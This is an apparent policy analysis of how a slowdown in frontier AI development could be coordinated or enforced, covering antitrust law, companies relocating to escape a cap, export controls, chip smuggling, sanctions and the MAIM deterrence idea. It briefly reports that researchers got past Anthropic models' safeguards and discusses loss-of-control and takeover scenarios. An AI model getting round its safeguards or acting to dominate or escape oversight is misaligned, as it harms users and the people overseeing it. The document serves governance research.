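Companies can avoid violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by slowing down independently, and one may copy another's slowdown as long as they haven't agreed on it. Publicly promising to slow down if others do is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a call that Valassis would end a price war if its rival went along. The rival hadn't agreed to anything, but the Commission treated the remarks as an invitation to collude. A conditional promise to slow down has a similar form. Regulators may well be more tolerant of a statement about safety than of one about prices, but a cautious lawyer would not assume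 so.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny. Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. The Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause presents the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form". Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need an exemption is compatible with this, because a company needs no exemption to improve its own safety or let in outside evaluators, but might need one to agree with competitors on a slower pace.

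### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed a narrower agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. The developers study the danger, add safeguards and resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. This would interfere with competition less than a permanent rate cap, because developers would carry on as usual until a model failed a test.

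The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily, with only public pressure to enforce the pause. This carries the least antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but it gives developers the least assurance that others will follow. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. This would give them much more assurance but is the version most exposed to Section 1.

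In the third version, a single auditor tests everyone's models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. METR might suit this role, since it already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor could keep competitors from learning each other's secrets, and its judgement would be more credible than a company's own. But the developers would still have agreed to stop together, and US courts have long held that companies can conspire through a middleman. In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The antitrust problem largely disappears because the companies are obeying the government and have no agreement with one another.

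### Competition law in Europe

European Union law raises the same problem but leaves more room for a defence. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

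The same article allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary to achieve it, and substantial competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. It counted the benefits to the environment as well as the savings on electricity bills. Developers could try a similar argument about safety, but unlike the manufacturers, they would be delaying their best products.

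### Making coordination legal

US companies could ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A favourable letter would help, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Joint safety research is easier to protect. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge registered research ventures by the rule of reason, and the ventures face smaller damages. The Act would do little to protect a pause, because it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research.

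The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, offers stronger protection. Companies that join a voluntary agreement under government supervision can cite that agreement as a defence in an antitrust case. The government used the act this way in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. A president would have to accept that slowing AI development served national defence, and Trump's response to Amodei suggests he would not.

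Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or agree on rules that keep new competitors out. An exemption limited to pauses, with a government official present and an expiry date, would be much harder to abuse. Each company would still be free to stay out of any agreement.

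US antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so companies don't need an exemption to ask the government for a binding limit. If Congress then made Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait compulsory, US companies could slow down together without an agreement among themselves.

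## Would a national cap push AI development abroad?

A compulsory cap would bind every developer within reach of American law. A developer that wanted to keep its old pace would have to move its company, computing or staff to a country with looser rules, which is called jurisdiction shopping. Leakage is the share of the restricted work that reappears abroad as a result. Leakage would depend partly on what the cap restricts.

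### Options for a national cap

The AI Futures Project would introduce its options from August 2026 roughly in order of difficulty, starting with a temporary halt. The government would then either require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing to customers and eventually 25% to published safety research, or apply the nine-month rule to models that assist AI research. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it to make models more capable. It would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to advance safety without advancing capabilities too much.

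The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit, which in the Project's example is about 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would run a combined risk of about 42%, which is alarming but lower than the 75% the same example assumes at full speed. The Project thinks a ceiling would work best if assessors were competent and honest, but it would be the easiest option for a government to abuse, because nobody could prove that an assessor had been biased against a particular company.

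The proposals deal with China's likely response but not with American companies leaving, and a company could easily avoid some of them if Congress worded them carelessly. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the United States and rents another 20 in Abu Dhabi. If the minimum shares apply only to American data centres, the company can use five units at home and all 20 abroad, 25 in total, to make its models more capable. If they apply to all the computing power it uses, it can use only six. Similarly, if the nine-month rule covered only research done on American soil, a company's London office could use the newest assistant to write code for the next model and send the code to San Francisco.

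Congress has not passed any cap. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar called a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress.

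The companies' own proposals mostly concern model releases. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's June plan would make developers submit models for government testing, but the testers couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release. Neither plan would do much about an unreleased model that a company uses to build the next one.

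### What can move, and how fast

A company could leave in stages. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large American developer.

| What moves | Time needed | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Files of a finished model | Hours | Export licences |
| A training run | Days to weeks, if chips are free abroad | Shortage of large sites |
| Legal seat | Months | Taxes, shareholders |
| Research staff | Months to years | Visas, families, colleagues |
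| Data centres | One to three years | Power, chips, capital, export licences |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A company could copy it abroad in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. It could then rent computing there and train the next model without moving any staff, because engineers can run the job from San Francisco.

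Developers who moved abroad to avoid a cap would have difficulty finding enough chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, China had 15%, and all other countries had about a tenth. Other customers were already using most of that tenth.

New sites could change this within a few years. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that total AI chip capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips would make up at most a ninth of the total in two years. A developer could therefore move most of its computing abroad by building its next sites there, without shipping any old chips. For the same reason, a government that controls where new chips go doesn't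 need to guard the old ones very closely. The supply of new chips is easy to watch because a few American companies design most of them and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them.

American companies are already building in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. These projects aren't leakage, because there was no cap to avoid. But Gulf states offer cheap energy and a lot of capital, so they would be an obvious place to go if there were a cap. However, Microsoft needed American export licences for the advanced chips it sent to the United Arab Emirates, and a government serious about a cap could refuse such licences or attach conditions. Trivium China's *China announces its own “foreign direct product rule” for REE-related exports* (2025) describes the American rule that extends these controls to chips made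 in other countries with US technology.

Moving a company's legal seat abroad is mostly paperwork. The company sets up a foreign parent, and its shareholders swap their shares for shares in the parent. American tax law already disregards the move if the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, and a cap could use the same test.

Staff often stay behind when a company moves its head office. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023 because it still wanted engineers who lived there. If AI did most of the research, a developer might manage with a small team abroad, so the need for local staff may become a weaker reason to stay.

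A cap that lasted a few months would probably push little AI development abroad. Companies could copy their models to other countries, but they would struggle to find anywhere there to train successors. A cap that lasted several years would give them time to build the facilities they needed.

### Where it trains, who owns it and where it sells

A national cap can apply to training done in the country, developers based there, or models sold there. Take a company that is incorporated in Delaware, employs its researchers in San Francisco and trains its models in Texas. The table shows which moves would free it from each kind of cap.

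| What the company does | Cap on training in the US | Cap on American developers | Cap on models sold in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in Abu Dhabi | Escapes | Still bound | Still bound |
| Moves its legal seat to Singapore | Still bound | Escapes if only the seat counts | Still bound |
| Does both | Escapes | Escapes if only the seat counts | Still bound |
| Stops selling in the US | Still bound | Still bound | Escapes |
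| Trains in Abu Dhabi and keeps the new model in-house | Escapes | Still bound | Escapes |

The last row is the most worrying case for a limit on successor models. The company keeps selling its older models to Americans and uses the new one only for research, which the cap is meant to slow.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Such a company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it copied the training data in another country. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A US cap could avoid this gap by barring a company from selling anything in the United States if it exceeded the permitted pace anywhere in the world.

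Rules on ownership are harder to escape if they apply regardless of where a company is registered. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes one American attempt, guidance meant to stop Chinese AI companies from obtaining advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. Rules can also apply to individuals wherever they work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and companies began withdrawing American staff within days.

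If a cap combined all three bases, the Delaware company could escape it only by selling itself to foreign owners, training abroad and giving up its American customers. Even then, any Americans on its staff might still need permission to work there. Congress would have to state clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the United States.

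### When companies threaten to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But it had also lobbied to soften the draft. OpenAI had feared that the Act would treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and the final version did not. So the threat may have helped to change the law even though OpenAI never carried it out.

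Californians had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that leaving wouldn't help, since the bill covered any developer doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so Kwon's warning was never tested. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the main Californian developers stayed. OpenAI also committed to remaining in California when the state's attorney general allowed it to restructure in October 2025.

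Companies have been more willing to withhold products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the European Union (EU) about two months after its wide release elsewhere in 2023. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer the EU its next models that handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about six months late. Each company kept developing at its usual pace while withholding these products. An American company would give up much more by withholding its products from the United States.

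This is only moderately reassuring about a cap. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a frontier developer, whereas a nine-month wait could put it behind its competitors. A company that bluffed over SB 1047 might follow through on a threat to leave over a cap.

### What carbon pricing suggests

Economists have studied leakage for decades because a country that taxes carbon may drive its steel and cement production abroad. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined the results of 25 modelling studies. Typical estimates of leakage ran from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% when countries also charged for the carbon in their imports, a measure that resembles a cap on models sold in the country.

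Studies of whether national limits on carbon pushed emissions abroad give mixed results. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) compared the emissions of about 1,100 companies in different countries from 2007 to 2014, and found no sign that the European carbon market had led them to shift emissions out of Europe. But the carbon price was low for much of that time, and factories at risk of moving received many of their permits for free. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that the goods that countries with binding Kyoto Protocol targets imported from countries without them accounted for about 8% more carbon emissions.

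If AI research leaked at the average rate of 14%, a cap that halved the pace of American developers would leave them at 57% of their old pace instead of 50%. That loss would be tolerable, but the comparison with carbon understates the problem. A cut in carbon emissions helps even if factories elsewhere offset part of it, whereas the AI frontier moves as fast as the fastest developer. If one of five equal companies moved abroad and carried on at full speed, leakage would be only 20%, but the frontier would advance almost as fast as before.

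Carbon emissions can also shift abroad without any factory moving. When some countries burn less oil, the price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if American developers stopped buying chips, foreign developers could buy them at lower prices. The AI Futures Project's options largely avoid this, because companies would keep using their chips to serve customers.

### The American order of June 2026

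A government can also try to stop AI development from moving abroad by restricting foreigners' access to models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying the order covered foreigners “whether inside or outside the United States”. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in America. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

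The government was worried about hacking, not relocation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and that a US company had alerted officials. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later it told the company that a licence was “no longer required” for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it wasn't clear why the government had changed its mind.

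The same power could support a cap. A company forbidden to share a new model with foreigners couldn't legally give it to a research branch in London or load it onto a foreign partner's computers. The department acted by letter, without new legislation, and Anthropic complied the same day. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly.

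The order probably would not have survived in court. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export as long as the software itself stayed where it was. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access. Congress would have little need to pass it if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order by the end of June.

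An export order also can't stop a company from starting again abroad. It covers existing models, and researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Export law can apply to technical know-how too, but officials can't easily police what someone remembers. Orders like this one may even encourage developers to build their next models abroad, since those that stay could lose all their foreign customers overnight.

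### China's controls on leaving

China tightened its controls after a company had left. Rong Zhihui's *China's “AI ban” shakes the world* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, describes the case of Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus moved its head office and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and barred the purchase in April 2026, when the staff had been in Singapore for most of a year. In August Manus announced that it would remain independent.

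Rules China issued in June 2026 deal with this gap. Companies in sensitive sectors now need approval to transfer staff abroad, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* (2026) reports that China has also expanded travel restrictions on leading AI researchers and told start-ups such as Moonshot to refuse American money unless they have prior clearance.

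In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Rong, the restrictions would cover a large model if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten best in the world. A developer would need permission to sell such a model's technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad, or install an unpublished version on foreign servers. A change of ownership involving a foreign buyer would also need permission. The core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data could not leave the country at all, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

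Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, the kind of access that the American order treated as an export. Public comments closed on November 15, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

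China designed these controls to keep valuable technology in the country, and they would need changes to support a cap. Under the draft, Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing, so a developer could still train overseas. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, is largely exempt because it is an open-weight model, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of about the same size, is covered. Under a cap, an exemption like this would reward developers for publishing their models, which rivals anywhere could then use to build successors.

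The United States could copy the controls on technology and ownership more easily than those on people. The Supreme Court has treated foreign travel as a protected liberty since *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), so a law that kept AI researchers from leaving the country would immediately be challenged in court. An American cap would have to rely on denying chips and customers to the companies abroad that researchers might join.

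## Can a cap be enforced against developers in countries that reject it?

An American law can't bind a developer in Hangzhou or Paris whose government rejects the cap. Countries that support the cap would have to slow that developer by withholding what it needs, closing markets to it or threatening its project. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most forceful. The times are rough estimates.

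| Measure | Time before it slows the developer | Who bears the cost, apart from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access to one's own models | Days to months | AI companies that lose customers |
| Closing a market to its models | Months to years | Customers who lose a cheaper product |
| Restricting rented computing | Weeks to months | Data centre owners in other countries |
| Withholding chips | Months to two years | Chip designers |
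| Withholding chipmaking machines | Two years or more | Equipment makers, many in allied countries |
| Financial sanctions | Days to months | Banks and trading partners |
| Disabling the project | At once | Everyone, if the target retaliates |

Most of these measures work best against a country with no advanced chip industry. A developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi trains on American-designed chips and could not replace them for years. China is harder to constrain because it has strong developers, its own chipmakers and several ways to retaliate.

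### Refusing access to models

A developer can refuse to serve customers from a country that rejects the cap. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. Anthropic's head of national security told the US Senate that no other frontier company had gone that far (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

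A ban like this takes effect within hours, but a rival that trains its own models loses only the help it was getting from American ones. It would probably keep some of that help. Anthropic describes Chinese developers opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions, and a developer that one company shuts out can turn to another's models, as Moonshot did.

### Closing a market

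A government can also require foreign developers to follow its rules if they want to sell to its citizens. The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including against companies based outside the EU. These companies must appoint a representative inside the EU to deal with regulators. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

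The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small developer, the €15 million limit matters more. Going by CAISI's valuation figures, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only about $110 million, so the maximum fine would be around 15% of that. But the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, so its most credible threat is to close the European market to it.

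The EU AI Act does little to restrain a developer that trains a model but doesn't sell it in Europe. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others. If a company in Shenzhen uses a new model only to build the next one, the Commission has no authority over that model, even if the company sells an older model in Europe.

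The EU could close this gap by barring any company that exceeded the cap anywhere in the world from its market, as the US could under a cap of its own. But Chinese developers have a large home market, and their government could replace some of the lost revenue, so many would probably give up their European sales rather than comply.

A market ban is weaker still if the model's weights are public. When Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model behind it.

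### Restricting rented computing

A developer can train on American chips by renting them instead of buying them. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Those companies could still rent them. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes rented computing as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips.

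The Commerce Department's rule of November 19, 2026, was meant to close that path. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the chips' owner starts serving such customers later. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on.

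The threshold for "significant" computing is low, at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which China's draft export controls begin to cover a model. A developer can't easily avoid the threshold by combining many small sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

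The rule disrupted the rental business within about two weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, collects reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. By the firm's count, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them.

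Chinese developers could respond by training at home and serving their customers from abroad, which would free their domestic chips for research. Serving customers is also easier to split among small, separate sites than training is. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, might close this gap. For a cap, this gap matters less than the one in Southeast Asia, because American inspectors could visit the site and any limit on training in the United States would apply to it.

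Much of the cost falls on Malaysia and other countries that had no part in the decision. Data centre owners there bought chips legally and then lost their tenants. These countries may be less willing to support a cap later.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip controls work because only a few companies can do some of the steps in making an AI chip. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips, using mostly American software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that a factory needs to print the finest circuits efficiently, and China can't legally buy them.

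The United States controls several of these steps only indirectly, through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law covers a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or used a factory whose main equipment depends on them. Almost every advanced chip factory has such equipment. In September 2020, the rule forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, although neither company is American. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for AI chips.

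Washington still needs its allies, particularly to supply and maintain chipmaking machines. In December 2024, it exempted countries with similar export controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Some senators now want to compel allies to match American restrictions, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. If the United States rejected a cap, other countries would find it much harder to use these controls against it. For example, the Dutch company ASML gets the light source for its most advanced machines from a factory in San Diego.

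#### What China can buy

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China but allows limited sales of the H200, an older chip that can still train advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. It limits a product's shipments to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers, and it requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

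By late 2026 few H200s were entering mainland China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. At the same 40% of top speed, those chips could complete the training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about five days. China's own import policy was therefore holding back its developers, at least for the time being.

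#### What China can make or smuggle

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic favours tighter controls and would benefit from them. The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because Huawei isn't China's only chip designer and Nvidia sells to the whole world, while most of Huawei's chips stay in China. In late 2025, Chhabra estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones.

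China can make up for some of the difference by running larger numbers of weaker chips. That takes much more electricity, which China has. By Chhabra's figures, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

Smuggling may add a lot to China's supply of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips.

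Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China records where the goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. The figures also include ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China. The prices are harder to explain, because servers that come through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about as much as a server full of AI chips.

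Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The rest of their estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private data, so a million chips is plausible but much less certain. Criminal cases also suggest that the trade is large. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

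Better enforcement of export controls could therefore widen the US lead in computing power considerably. One study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if it tightened its controls. The 2025 survey of AI supercomputers put the ratio at about five to one. The two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much China gains from rented and smuggled chips.

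#### Do controls slow China down or make it self-sufficient?

Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese developers, who say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint and blame export controls for it. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, likewise says DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money to spend on computing power than they can find computing power to buy.

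Critics reply that the shortage gives China a reason to build its own industry. When Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* called the policy a bet that time was on America's side, even as China hurried to replace American technology. China had some early success. The first controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than 14 nanometres, a label for how fine the circuits are, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Huawei released a phone in September 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

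But China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund date from the mid-2010s. When the US government offered it H200 chips in 2026, the Chinese government held most of them at the border. This suggests that selling chips to China wouldn't persuade its government to stop developing its own, though controls may still push it to spend more and make private companies more willing to buy Chinese chips.

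Both sides can be right about different periods. Controls reduce the computing power that Chinese developers have now and may increase what Chinese factories can make in the 2030s. The argument about self-sufficiency is therefore a weak objection to a cap that has to last one or two years, but it would be a strong objection to one that has to last 15.

A cap that slowed progress at the frontier would also make chip controls less effective, just when it depended on them most. The controls restrict new supplies but leave a country with the chips it already has. Normally, those chips would soon be too few to keep up, because total AI computing power has been more than tripling every year. With slower progress at the frontier, a rival would have longer to reach it with its existing chips, particularly as better algorithms let it do more with each one.

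### Sanctions

A government can also punish a developer directly. The milder American method is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. The company kept developing models, and by mid-2026 it had the open-weight model that was best at hacking.

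Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019, suffered more. Its revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021 after it lost its supply of advanced chips. By 2024 its revenue had almost recovered, and it was making its own AI chips. A listing can therefore set a company back several years, and it hurts most when the company depends on a part it can't get elsewhere.

Companies can evade the list by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended it to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In the truce that followed, China suspended its controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until November 9, 2026. China had retaliated on a smaller scale before. It restricted sales of critical minerals to American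 military users soon after an earlier round of chip controls, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

Financial sanctions are harsher. The US Treasury can freeze a company's assets, cut it off from the dollar and punish foreign banks that deal with it. In April 2018 it sanctioned the Russian company Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Aluminium prices rose by as much as 30% within two weeks, European manufacturers feared shortages, and the Treasury repeatedly postponed its deadlines before lifting the sanctions in January 2019. Similar sanctions on Alibaba would disrupt far more trade. They would be easier to use against a small developer such as Moonshot, but the Chinese government could pay the company's bills in yuan and let it use state-owned computers.

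### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states already have a more forceful way to restrain each other. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none of them tries.

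Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival would take large risks to stop a superintelligence project, because the project's owner might be able to disarm everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might die if the owner lost control of the system. Frontier AI also depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and difficult to defend. They expect states to begin with spying and covert interference and to resort to open attack only if those fail. They want governments to say clearly what would provoke each response, to build data centres far from cities, and eventually to let inspectors confirm that nobody is rushing to build superintelligence.

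MAIM would restrain the United States as well as China. If it works, it also weakens the usual objection to slowing down alone, because a country that falls behind can still stop the leader from using its advantage to dominate.

The threat is less suitable for enforcing a cap on each new generation of models. Suppose that a project has a probability p of ending in domination or catastrophe, and that its rival values this outcome at −100. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and an expected cost of 10 in retaliation. The rival gains from attacking only if

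0.5 × p × 100 > 10

which means p must be above 20%. An all-out attempt to build superintelligence might pass that test. A model that arrives two months earlier than the cap allows, and adds one percentage point of risk, would fall far short, and the developer's government would know it. It could therefore break the cap repeatedly by small amounts.

The difficulty of detection makes the test harder to pass. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that its intelligence about the project is correct, it should attack only if p would be above 40% for a real project. Satellite images can show data centres but not what happens inside them. A sudden improvement in algorithms, or a large team of AI agents working on their own successor, might look like ordinary business from outside. If AI could then improve itself within weeks, a state might learn of the danger too late to act.

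Many strategists worry more about escalation. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack because the victim can still retaliate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND point out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies instead on striking first. Governments might strike early on weak evidence or mistake a technical fault for sabotage. The target could bury its data centres or spread them out, leaving its rivals with only more violent options. Many data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so even a limited attack could look like the start of a war between nuclear powers.

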